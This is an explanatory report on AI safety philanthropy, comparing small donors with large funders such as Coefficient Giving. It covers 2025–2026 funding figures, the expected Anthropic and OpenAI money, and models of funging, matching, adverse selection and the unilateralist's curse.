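# Do small donors have an advantage over large funders in AI safety?

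## Who funds AI safety and what small donors are said to do better

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including human extinction. AI companies do some of this work themselves. Philanthropy funds much of the rest through grants to research nonprofits, policy institutes, training fellowships and many independent researchers.

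AI safety used to receive little funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, dates from 2000, and Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the sector's beginnings to a small group of private donors. As late as 2017, all donors together gave about $9 million, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million.

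Some people in the field argue that individuals with $5,000 or $50,000 to give can still do more good per dollar than professional funders, because they are free of the constraints that come with a staff, a board and a public reputation. Others reply that individuals know less and do less vetting, and would do better to follow professional advice or pool their money.

### Small donors, large funders and those in between

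A small donor is an individual who gives away up to about $250,000 of their own money a year, without staff. A large funder is a foundation or advisory body that directs millions of dollars a year through paid grantmakers. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches the large funders' own decisions about whom they will deal with.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists how much different organizations look for from the donors they work with. Coefficient Giving seeks partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and its *Partner With Us* promises them free, tailored advice. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, opens its private funds to people giving over $100,000 and its advisory service to those giving at least $1 million a year. Lightcone Commons, a joint grant round that began in 2026, has no strict minimum but asks that newcomers have a real chance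 of giving $50,000 in the coming round. A person who gives $100,000 a year can therefore already have professionals choose grants for them in a fairly personal way, while a person who gives $10,000 mostly has to choose between funds open to the public and finding grantees alone.

Those public funds are one kind of pooled fund, in which appointed grantmakers distribute money from many donors. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, takes gifts from anyone. The Astralis Foundation runs a pooled fund for richer people, with well over a dozen donors in several countries.

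A regrantor grants other people's money on their own judgment. Manifund, an online platform where donors can fund projects directly, also lets them give to regrantors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does something similar on a larger scale, with about 40 people each holding a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for grants between its main rounds. Regrantors matter to the argument because they decide alone, as small donors do, but don't give their own money.

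### Who gives how much

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The table gives Manifund's figures for AI safety as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Good Ventures | $409m | $1bn |
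| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m (estimate) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m | $200m (target) |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit funder | $30m | $100m (upper limit) |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund, UK and Sweden | no figure | $100m (target) |
| SFF | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds, new in 2026 | $0 | $45m |
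| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15m (estimate) | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m (estimate) |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that now makes grants | about $0 | $11m (extrapolated) |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | $10m (estimate) |
| Manifund | Platform for donors and regrantors | $6m | $8m (extrapolated) |
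| Transformative AI Fund | Pooled fund open to the public | $1.2m | $4m (estimate) |

Even the unmarked figures are less reliable than they look. Coefficient's $409 million is the total of the public grant lists of two of its funds, and Coefficient publishes some large grants late or not at all. Its own figure for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 is $351 million. The $1 billion is its 2026 allocation to catastrophic risks, a category that includes more than AI. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers other causes. Some money appears twice because funders give through one another.

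With those cautions, Coefficient accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 column and, if the other funders hit their targets, about 54 percent of the 2026 one. But the rows are not all separate sources of money. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. BlueDot received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient. In these cases different people decide where the money goes, but much of it still comes from one couple. A donor at the top of the small-donor range, giving $250,000, adds $1 for every $4,000 that Coefficient has set aside for 2026.

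### How a foundation makes a grant

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. Grantmakers also find projects by meeting people at conferences, reading new work, publishing requests for proposals (a single request can bring in 500), or thinking up an organisation and looking for someone to run it. The grantmaker then asks how much the project would matter if it went well. This involves less calculation than an outsider might expect. 80,000 Hours describes a mix of rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. The grantmaker also assesses the people involved. Applicants have reason to present themselves well, so the grantmaker asks former colleagues and neutral experts about them, and has to decide what to do with anything bad that turns up. Checking references, budget, plans, past conduct and possible harms is called due diligence.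 The grantmaker then settles the terms, such as whether the money is unrestricted or depends on milestones, and writes up the case for senior staff. At some institutions the case also goes to the donor, who usually knows the subject less well and can refuse. After approval, the funder signs a contract, sends the payment and arranges reporting. The grantmaker then checks in with the grantee, perhaps once a year or every other week.

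All this takes staff time, and at several large funders staff time limits spending more than money does. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says that a new AI grantmaker there would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money usually sits in an account for another year. Funders can also miss a grant altogether by deciding slowly. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, recalls seed money for two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower answer would probably have lost the researchers.

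People who say small donors have an advantage mostly mean that they can skip one of these steps. A donor who already knows the applicant doesn't have to search and needs fewer references, and a donor who answers to nobody doesn't need a written case or sign-off.

### The money expected from AI companies

The table may soon be out of date. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), it sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion at the listing price. Many of the company's 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares. Olson (2026),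 in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that the company matches employees' gifts of shares and that about half of them use the matching programme.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's own shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Those shares are worth roughly $55 billion at the listing price. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity, and Anthropic rules out using its shares for lobbying or political giving. It is unclear how much will reach independent safety groups. Anthropic keeps its own safety research inside the business, and its example of a use for the fund is helping workers displaced by AI.

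OpenAI's counterpart is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion. The foundation has barely begun giving to AI safety. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that includes AI model safety as well as biological and cyber defence. Manifund notes that by 1 November the foundation had not listed those grants or published a way to apply for them.

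Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation together could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI are public. That total covers all causes, from global health to animal welfare, but one twentieth of the lower figure would exceed Coefficient's planned 2026 budget for catastrophic risks.

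Little of this money is available yet. Under the terms in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders could at first sell, as a group, at most a tenth of their locked-up shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four further releases between 15 December and 2 February, a much larger one of 1.7 billion shares after the company reports its annual results, and more through 2027. Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The shares may be worth less by then. They opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30.

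Even when the shares are free, someone has to find grants worth making. 80,000 Hours expects the field to need dozens of new grantmakers. Coefficient expects to grow, but its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

### The case for small donors and the replies

In the spring of 2026, before Anthropic had announced its listing, advocates of individual giving based their case on this delay. They argued that a dollar spent in 2026 buys more than a dollar spent in 2028, because chances to influence policy come and go with elections, and new researchers and organisations take years to become useful. When the new fortunes arrive, their managers will at first be unable to create organisations and will choose among existing ones. So an individual who pays for a project's first months may influence where much larger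 sums go later.

The same advocates worry that if every donor takes advice from the same few people, or gives through the same few funds, the field will rely on one view of how AI could go well. Scattered individuals with different politics and acquaintances would support a wider range of views. The advocates accept that a donor who gives independently may forgo a tax deduction, and loses both the cover of a respected institution and the reassurance of professional vetting.

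Four advantages recur in arguments of this kind.

- Small donors can act fast. Advocates of direct giving say that good projects wait months for a foundation's answer while an individual can decide at once, and Manifund has built its platform on the promise of grants within days.
- Small donors know people whom the grantmakers have never met. Advocates expect donors who move in different circles to find different projects, and regranting applies the same idea to other people's money.
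- Small donors can back an illegible grantee, meaning a person or project whose merit is hard to show to someone without direct knowledge of it, or a controversial one. Advocates think large funders are reasonably good at second and third cheques to proven organisations, and much less good at judging something new and odd.
- Small donors can ignore reputational worries and some legal limits that bind foundations, for instance on political work. Advocates press this point hardest, and even 80,000 Hours, arguing for professional grantmaking, warns recruits that the people whose money they give away may forbid some of their favourite projects.

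The replies come mostly from professional grantmakers and people who advise them. They have an interest in the answer, as do Manifund and any advocate whose organisation needs donors. 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient and discloses this.

- Small donors have weaker information. Alex Lawsen, a grantmaker at Coefficient, says the job gives an inside view of ten organisations at once, and 80,000 Hours warns even professionals about adverse selection, the tendency of projects still seeking money to be worse than average because better-informed funders passed on them.
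- Small donors should defer, which means keeping their money but letting professionals say where it should go. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* offers partners recommendations drawn from hundreds of opportunities a year, and its staff advise smaller givers too: in *Suggestions for individual donors from Coefficient Giving* one grantmaker recommends a charity that funds neglected medical research.
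- Small donors should pool their money, so that one paid grantmaker can do the checking for all of them. Longview, Astralis and the Transformative AI Fund all run funds on this model, and it is the reply that advocates of direct giving like least, because the donors' differing views disappear into the judgment of whoever runs the fund.

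## Theory: what one more small donation changes

Whether small donors should choose projects themselves depends partly on what their money changes, which can differ from what it pays for. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, illustrates this with a $50 gift. Suppose GiveWell has $15 million to direct. It plans to fill a $5 million gap at a charity that distributes vitamin A, then spend the rest on malaria nets. A donor sends $50 to the vitamin charity. The charity still ends up with its $5 million, but GiveWell supplies $50 less of it and spends that $50 on nets, so the gift increases spending on nets rather than vitamin A. Funging means filling a gap that another funder would have filled, which frees that funder's money for other uses.

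### The value of a dollar

Call the project's value per dollar *v*, the chance that a large funder would have filled the gap *q*, and the value of a freed dollar *r*. The unit for *v* and *r* is the large funder's last dollar, meaning the least valuable dollar it still chooses to spend, which counts as 1. That is also its funding bar, the lowest value per dollar at which it makes a grant. With probability 1 − *q* the gift adds to the project, and with probability *q* it only frees money for something else. So on average a dollar is worth

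(1 − *q*)*v* + *qr*

Suppose a project is three times as good as the funder's last dollar (*v* = 3), and the funder would probably have paid for it anyway (*q* = 0.8). If the funder spends the freed dollar on its next-best project, *r* is 1 and the gift is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If nobody else would have paid for the project, the gift is worth the full 3. But being the only supporter doesn't help if the project is weak, since a gift to a project half as good as the funder's last dollar is worth only 0.5 even when *q* is 0.

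When *r* is 1, the gift beats the funder's last dollar by (1 − *q*)(*v* − 1). If funging is certain, this difference is zero, and the gift is worth exactly as much as that dollar. So a person who picks a charity from Coefficient's grant list and tops it up does about as well as Coefficient with its last dollar, without any research. To do better, a donor needs a project with a high *v* and a low *q*. Such projects are hard to find, because a competent funder is also looking for high *v*, and a low *q* can be a sign of adverse selection.

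A high *v* matters far more than small differences between projects near the bar. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, compares two ways to redirect $1 million that would otherwise go to a project at the bar. Moving it to a project ten times as good adds as much value as giving another $9 million to projects at the bar. Moving it to one that is 1.5 times as good adds only as much as another $500,000. A small donor can therefore do more good by funding one excellent, neglected project than by making many sensible choices among known charities.

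The chance *q* should cover every funder who might step in, not just Coefficient, the biggest. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a report for the donor adviser Founders Pledge, models all impact-minded funders as a single agent with one budget and one set of estimates. In that model, an outside donation to any project above the shared bar is worth exactly the bar, which is the case where *q* and *r* are both 1. Flynn-Do notes that the model leaves out disagreements between funders, opportunities open only to some of them, and funders who don't react when a gap closes. In practice, a project gets money if it appeals to at least one funder, and small donors' hopes of beating the bar depend on these departures from the model.

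Since late 2017, GiveWell has estimated, for every charity it recommends, how likely the charity is to displace other funders and what their money would otherwise do. *The fungibility question* (GiveWell, 2024) applies this method to a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimated a 20 percent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell didn't. In Togo the chance was 65 percent. GiveWell valued the Global Fund's alternative spending at about 14 percent of the malaria programme's value. If a dollar spent on the programme is worth 1, the formula gives a value of roughly 0.83 for a dollar donated in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo. Displacement alone would make giving in Togo about half as valuable as giving in Sokoto. GiveWell's full estimates were 30 times the value of a cash transfer in Sokoto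 and 11 times in Togo, so other differences matter too.

When a reader asked where the 20 and 65 percent probabilities came from, a GiveWell employee called them "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally checked such guesses by looking at whether programmes it declined found money elsewhere. These probabilities are even harder to estimate in AI safety, where funders have no common yardstick like the cash transfer and *v* is itself a guess. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) states that Coefficient can typically offer outside donors grant opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety spending. This rough range makes the *v* of 3 in the example above believable, although Coefficient was recruiting donors when it published the figure, and small donors give too little to get its advice.

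### The dispute of 2021

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has supplied much of AI safety's money. In late 2021, people in the movement argued over whether small gifts still mattered. Donors had committed about $46 billion to its causes and were spending about 1 percent of that a year. The argument was mostly about what this report calls *r*.

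Defenders of small gifts began with diminishing returns. They said a charity has no exact point at which it is full, so what matters is how much good the next dollar does. In their toy model, the first $1 billion spent on a problem like AI alignment produces 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion produces 100, and the next $100 billion produces 10. Donors who give the first $10 billion average 190 units per dollar, and their last dollar produces 100. Small donors who then add $1 million also get 100 units per dollar, because their gift is too small to use up the $1 billion of funding still needed at that rate. A second billionaire who instead adds $10 billion does use it up, and averages only 19.

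The defenders also assumed that the large donors would eventually give away nearly everything. If a small donor's $1,000 led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) to give a grantee $1,000 less, Open Philanthropy would spend the difference on something else near its bar, perhaps years later. *r* would then be about 1, and a small gift would be roughly as good as a large funder's last dollar whether or not funging happens.

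Critics thought this depended on how Open Philanthropy decided what to spend, and they considered three possibilities.

- Open Philanthropy might spend a fixed sum each year on the best projects it could find. A freed dollar would then go to the next project in line, and the defenders would be right.
- It might fund everything above a fixed bar. Every project above the bar would already have its money, so a freed dollar would stay in the bank.
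- It might fund every excellent project it had time to examine. A freed dollar would again stay in the bank, because the shortage was of time.

The critics found the limit on time most plausible because so little of the money was going out. On that view, *r* is close to 0, and a gift to a well-supported charity is in effect a gift to Dustin Moskovitz. The dollar in the earlier example is then worth 0.6 instead of 1.4.

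They also worried about *v* and *q*. An amateur might have little reason to think a project was good if Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it, and the project might not need more money if Open Philanthropy had. Asking Open Philanthropy might not settle the matter. A funder that says it will fill a gap gives others a reason not to contribute, so a funder that wants others to contribute has a motive to be vague.

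The defenders answered that a funder with more money left must eventually lower its bar slightly to spend it, so extra money still does good. They said Open Philanthropy was spending slowly because it expected to find better grants as its staff and the field grew. One critic replied that patience might make sense for global poverty, where invested money can grow faster than the poorest countries do, but made little sense for AI. If transformative AI could arrive within decades, waiting leaves less time for alignment work.

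So the two sides disagreed about whether money saved is about as good as money spent now. But they gave much of the same practical advice, telling small donors to support people they knew personally and to make grants too small for a foundation to bother with. In those cases *q* is near 0, so *r* hardly affects the result. The dispute matters most for a donor who wants to add to a well-known organisation's funding.

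Neither side's view of *r* held for long. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 wiped out a large part of the committed money. By August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund expected to turn away projects it considered worth funding, totaling about $640,000 a month (calebp 2023, *EA Funds organisational update*). That fund would have used a freed dollar almost at once, much as the defenders had assumed.

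### When staff time is the limit

By 2026 the critics' picture fitted Coefficient better, since its grantmakers said that staff time limited its giving more than money did. The best evidence comes from its technical AI safety team. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) reports that the team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, while the value per dollar stayed about the same. If money had been the limit, the extra grants would probably have been noticeably weaker. The team was judging its own grants in an article meant to attract applicants, but the growth in spending is consistent with a shortage of staff.

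Suppose a freed dollar goes unspent for a year and then buys 70 percent of what it would have bought immediately. The value of a gift to the project with *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8 falls from 1.4 to 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.16. If the dollar goes unspent for two years and loses value at the same rate, the gift is worth just under 1.

A donor who copies a large funder's list now does worse. A donation to an ordinary grantee at the bar (*v* = 1), with the same 80 percent chance of funging, was worth 1 when freed money moved at once, and is now worth 0.76. A donation to a project with *v* = 3 that nobody else would fund is still worth 3. Finding such a project therefore has a larger advantage over copying the list, which makes a donor's own judgment more valuable if it is good.

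The 0.7 is an illustration, and the real figure could be higher. Money earns returns while it waits, and the people spending it learn. Stein-Perlman reports that most of the well-informed donors among his friends regret their earlier gifts, which suggests that some delay is worthwhile. Coefficient Giving has also been trying to spend faster. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes shorter investigations, quicker decisions and larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That single grant moves about as much money as five new grantmakers might in their first year, at Muehlhauser's lower estimate of $30 million each. A freed dollar may therefore be spent without delay, though it may go towards enlarging an already very large grant.

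It is also debatable how much of the grantmaker shortage is Coefficient's own choice. In the comments on Muehlhauser (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an applicant posted a rejection email giving the number of applications for the new posts as over 1,500. Muehlhauser says Coefficient won't hire below a high bar, partly because its managers are short of time too. The cause makes no difference to a small donor, since the money is delayed either way.

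A shortage of grantmaking staff also lowers *q* for some projects. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has recommended grants for SFF, told Muehlhauser that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, and asked how that fitted with a shortage of grantmakers. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient likes may still need money, and their implications for a small donor are quite different.

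- The group may want a wider range of funders. Its work can then be well above the bar while Coefficient's money cannot fill the whole gap, so *v* is high and *q* is low.
- The group's next project may be worthwhile but below Coefficient's bar. Here *q* is close to 0 but *v* is below 1, unless the donor has good reason to think Coefficient is wrong.
- The group may have found new uses for money soon after a grant, when Coefficient has no time to look again.
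- The group may be waiting in Coefficient's queue for a renewal or an expansion.

If a grant is delayed only because Coefficient hasn't had time for it, a small gift lets the work start sooner, but Coefficient may later give less because of it. The formula leaves out the value of starting sooner. 80,000 Hours argues that this value can be large, since a project that survives the wait might still have done much more with an earlier start. Muehlhauser also raises the possibility that a big grant has already gone through but the news hasn't spread, in which case *q* is 1.

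An outsider will struggle to tell these situations apart. In the forum thread *What would your organisation do with extra funding*, Ryan Kidd of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, describes it as well funded by Coefficient but keen to grow from 100 fellows per round to 120, at $40,800 for each extra fellow. A $40,800 donation may add a fellow, or may reduce Coefficient's next cheque by the same amount. A donation to Forethought, a research group, looks more likely to increase its budget. Its *2025 Fundraiser* sought $3.9 million to expand and operate up to June 2027, or $2.4 million to continue at its existing size. Coefficient and Longview had both endorsed Forethought and were recommending it to other donors. This suggests that Good Ventures was not going to fill the whole gap, though another of those donors might.

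A donor can guarantee a low *q* by waiting until every other funder has decided and then funding whatever is left. Stein-Perlman calls this uncooperative. If every donor does it, good projects stall while their supporters wait for one another to give.

### Gifts that unlock other money

A small gift can also lead a large funder to give more. Coefficient says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. Such a grantee can accept more from Good Ventures only if it raises more elsewhere. If it caps a single funder's share of its budget at *s*, each dollar from other donors lets it accept another *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars from that funder. That is $1 at a cap of one half, $2 at two thirds, and 50 cents at one third. Coefficient puts the usual effect at about $1 and calls it an implicit match.

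It would be wrong to count the unlocked dollar as a free gift, because it would have done something else. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) shows the correction with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on pills and thereby gets a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750. By the same logic, a dollar that certainly adds to a project and unlocks *m* dollars from a large funder is worth

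*v* + *m*(*v* − *r*)

where *r* is now the value the large funder's money would have had elsewhere. With *v* = 3, *m* = 1 and *r* = 1, the gift is worth 5. With *v* = 1 it is worth 1, and the match adds nothing. With *v* = 0.8 it is worth 0.6, less than it would be with no match, because it pulls the large funder's money out of something better. If that money would have sat idle and *r* is 0.7, the first gift rises to 5.3, provided that releasing it takes little of the grantmakers' time.

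The value of a gift therefore depends a good deal on whose money it attracts. In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, abrahamrowe (2025) points out that moving $1 million from a use worth 95 units per dollar to one worth 105 does as much good as moving it from a use worth nothing to one worth 10. Coefficient would usually put its money to good use anyway, but an employer's matching money might otherwise do no good, in which case a one-for-one match doubles the value of the gift.

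An implicit match works only if the cap binds, meaning that Coefficient is willing to give more and the grantee is turning it down. At the time of the 2021 dispute, many donors believed that Open Philanthropy refused to pay more than half of any budget, so that every outside dollar brought in another. Its leadership said that paying half made it nervous but that it sometimes paid 95 percent, and estimated that each outside dollar brought in less than one of its own. Outside money also has to be scarce, because if other donors would have supplied the outside share anyway, one more gift doesn't bring in any more from Coefficient.

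A formal match in 2023 had both outcomes. Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that the public gave to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, up to $3.5 million for each fund over six months. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to its other grants in the same area, so *r* was not 0. By 21 December, more than a month before the deadline, donors to the Long-Term Future Fund had used up its $3.5 million. A $1 gift to that fund in September drew $2 from Open Philanthropy, but later donors would probably have drawn that $2 anyway. The Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million by then, and its staff did not expect to reach the limit, so each $1 given there did move $2 of Open Philanthropy's money.

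GiveWell (2011) warned that the more leverage a donor claims, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging the donor. A large funder can just as easily think that its own money attracted the small donor's dollar. Coefficient bases its figure of 2 to 5 times Good Ventures' marginal spending partly on these matches, so a donor who doubles the figure to allow for a match counts the same money twice.

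## Theory: when to defer or pool

To do better than a large funder's last dollar, a small donor needs to find an excellent project that nobody else would fund. But many projects that others won't fund are weak, and a few could do harm. Telling the excellent ones from the rest also takes time, which a person giving $5,000 may reasonably not want to spend. People advise small donors to defer to professionals or pool their money because of these three difficulties.

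### Projects that professionals have refused

Suppose 100 projects are looking for money and 30 of them are good. Professional funders examine them all. They refuse 60 percent of the good projects, because they are cautious and make mistakes, and 90 percent of the bad ones. That leaves 18 good and 63 bad projects unfunded. Because of this adverse selection, a donor who learns that a project was refused should lower their estimate of the chance that it is good from 30 percent to 22 percent (18 in 81).

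Whether that drop changes the decision depends on how valuable the good projects are. Suppose a dollar given to a good project does 4 times as much good as the large funder's last dollar, and a dollar given to a bad project does none. A project picked at random is then worth 1.2 per dollar and a refused one 0.89, so the refusal moves it from just above the funding bar of 1 to just below. If a good project is worth 10, a refused one is still worth 2.2. The professionals in this example also refuse more good projects (18) than they fund (12), so a donor looking for neglected work still has good projects to find.

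The 22 percent figure applies only if the professionals refused the project because of its quality. If a funder excludes that category of work, can't legally pay for a political campaign, or had no time to read the application, its refusal gives no information about quality and the chance stays at 30 percent. So how much a donor should defer to a refusal depends on the reason for it. Often the donor doesn't know whether any professional has examined a project. If professionals examined only half of the projects, one that still lacks money has about a 27 percent chance of being good.

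A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund described some real applications that the fund refused, with the details disguised. One academic proposed safety research that seemed new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field recognised it as routine. Another application had endorsements and the right vocabulary, but the grantmakers couldn't distinguish the work from research that makes AI more capable. Some applicants had produced nothing, or nothing very good, with an earlier grant. In other cases, inquiries found credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues. A donor reading only the proposal would have missed most of this. Private donors or other funders later funded many of these projects.

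Several donors told one of the fund's managers that they had backed projects because they were confident the fund would approve them, but more slowly. The fund had already rejected some of those projects.

Even a donor who gets there first has the same problem. If the professionals would have said yes, the gift mostly frees their money for something else. It adds to the project only if they would have said no, and projects they would refuse are worse on average. In the example, professionals would fund 19 of the 100 projects. If a refused project is worth 0.89 and the freed money is worth 1, the gift is worth 0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 1 = 0.91, leaving out any gain from an earlier start. A donor who values a random project at 1.2 might mistakenly use that figure instead of 0.89 and get 1.16. Speed helps most when the project would otherwise end before the professionals answered.

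In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman recommends asking the grantmakers who might know more. Many will say privately whether they turned a project down, and often why. They don't always, because some reasons are confidential and explaining every refusal takes time. Some funders also worry that a published opinion would spread and decide an applicant's chances with every funder. Manifund checked with other funders on only about 2 of its first 20 grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them.

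A donor's own knowledge can also outweigh a refusal. If a donor who has worked with many applicants approves 70 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, her approval raises a refused project's chance of being good from 22 to 40 percent, which is higher than a random project's. This works only if she knows something the professionals didn't. If her approval is based on the same CV and writing sample they read, it adds little.

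Working in AI safety doesn't guarantee that kind of knowledge. In one forum discussion, a safety researcher who earned enough to be a mid-sized donor hesitated to fund an organisation that Open Philanthropy had passed over. Another said that grantmakers know far more about competing applications, possible harms and private facts about applicants. Others replied that Open Philanthropy couldn't evaluate everything and preferred groups with a track record, so a researcher could usefully back people who didn't have one yet. 80,000 Hours similarly tells would-be professionals that philanthropy isn't an efficient market, and that part of the job is to find out why others passed and whether they were right.

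Donors who become known for funding projects that others refused also attract people who want to exploit them. Stein-Perlman accepts that a donor who is never exploited will miss some great opportunities, but advises giving up a little value to be harder to exploit. For instance, donors shouldn't reward people for holding back a request until it is urgent, which is awkward for donors whose main advantage is speed.

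### One donor's mistake

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the introduction of rabbits to Australia to illustrate what can happen when any one of many people can act without the others' consent. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

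In their model, *N* well-meaning people each estimate the value of an action, with independent errors, and act if the estimate is above zero. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a chance *p* of misjudging it as good, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 20 donors each have a 5 percent chance of misjudging a harmful project and funding it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. With five donors it is 23 percent. This can happen even if no donor is careless or selfish, because the most optimistic donor decides whether the project gets funded, and the highest estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. Donors who think a project is harmful can't offset another donor's grant the way sceptics in a stock market can bet against an overpriced share.

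The curse matters only where a small grant can do harm. If a weak project produces a paper that nobody reads, only the money and the researcher's time are lost. But the damage can be much larger than the grant if a combative spokesperson puts officials off AI safety, a careless researcher publishes dangerous information, or a dishonest person gains influence through the funding.

A defender of early-stage funding compared two imaginary portfolios of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do almost nothing. Funding everything yields about 600 units of net good, while cautious selection might reject the one great success. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding everything does net harm and careful selection is very valuable. The defender guessed that the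 first portfolio is closer to reality because the best projects do more good than the worst do harm. This guess about AI safety rests on intuition, and it probably holds better for theoretical research than for lobbying.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They can share evidence before deciding. They can also raise their own standards by asking what the action is worth if everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four should require at least one. Raising standards this way requires no communication, but a donor has to guess how many others are considering the same project.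 People can also leave the decision to the group, such as by majority vote, or to one person. Choosing that person by a trait unrelated to optimism, such as height, works well.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle. People who defied their contemporaries have often brought progress, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had imagined how everyone with access to them would vote. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. The original paper replies that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse partly corrected for it. The second reply also applies to AI safety, where one couple supplies most of the money and advisers urge everyone else to defer, so a little more willingness to act alone may be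 an improvement.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the narrower objection that the curse affects people who take their own estimates at face value, not everyone who acts alone. A donor who has allowed for being the most optimistic person, and still thinks the project is good, has already made most of the correction that the curse requires.

### One funder's mistake

Bostrom and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies when any one person can block an action, as with a veto at the UN Security Council. A funder that supplies nearly all of a field's money has much the same power, because a project it refuses may never start.

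If three funders each wrongly refuse 40 percent of good projects and judge independently, all three will refuse the same good project only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). This lower chance of a good project going unfunded is the strongest theoretical reason to want small donors who judge independently.

More funders also fund more bad projects. If each of the three funds 10 percent of bad projects, the chance that at least one funds a given bad project is 27 percent. With 30 good and 70 bad projects, as before, the second and third funders add about 10 good projects and 12 bad ones. If a good project is worth 4 per dollar and a bad one nothing, the added grants are worth about 1.8 per dollar, well above the bar. But if each bad project does 4 units of harm per dollar, the added grants do more harm than good.

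All of these figures assume that donors judge independently, but donors in a small field share friends, reading and advisers. The table shows what happens if everyone follows a shared view some or all of the time.

| | Always independent | Shared view half the time | Always a shared view |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 20 donors funds a harmful project | 64% | 35% | 5% |
| All three funders refuse a good project | 6% | 23% | 40% |

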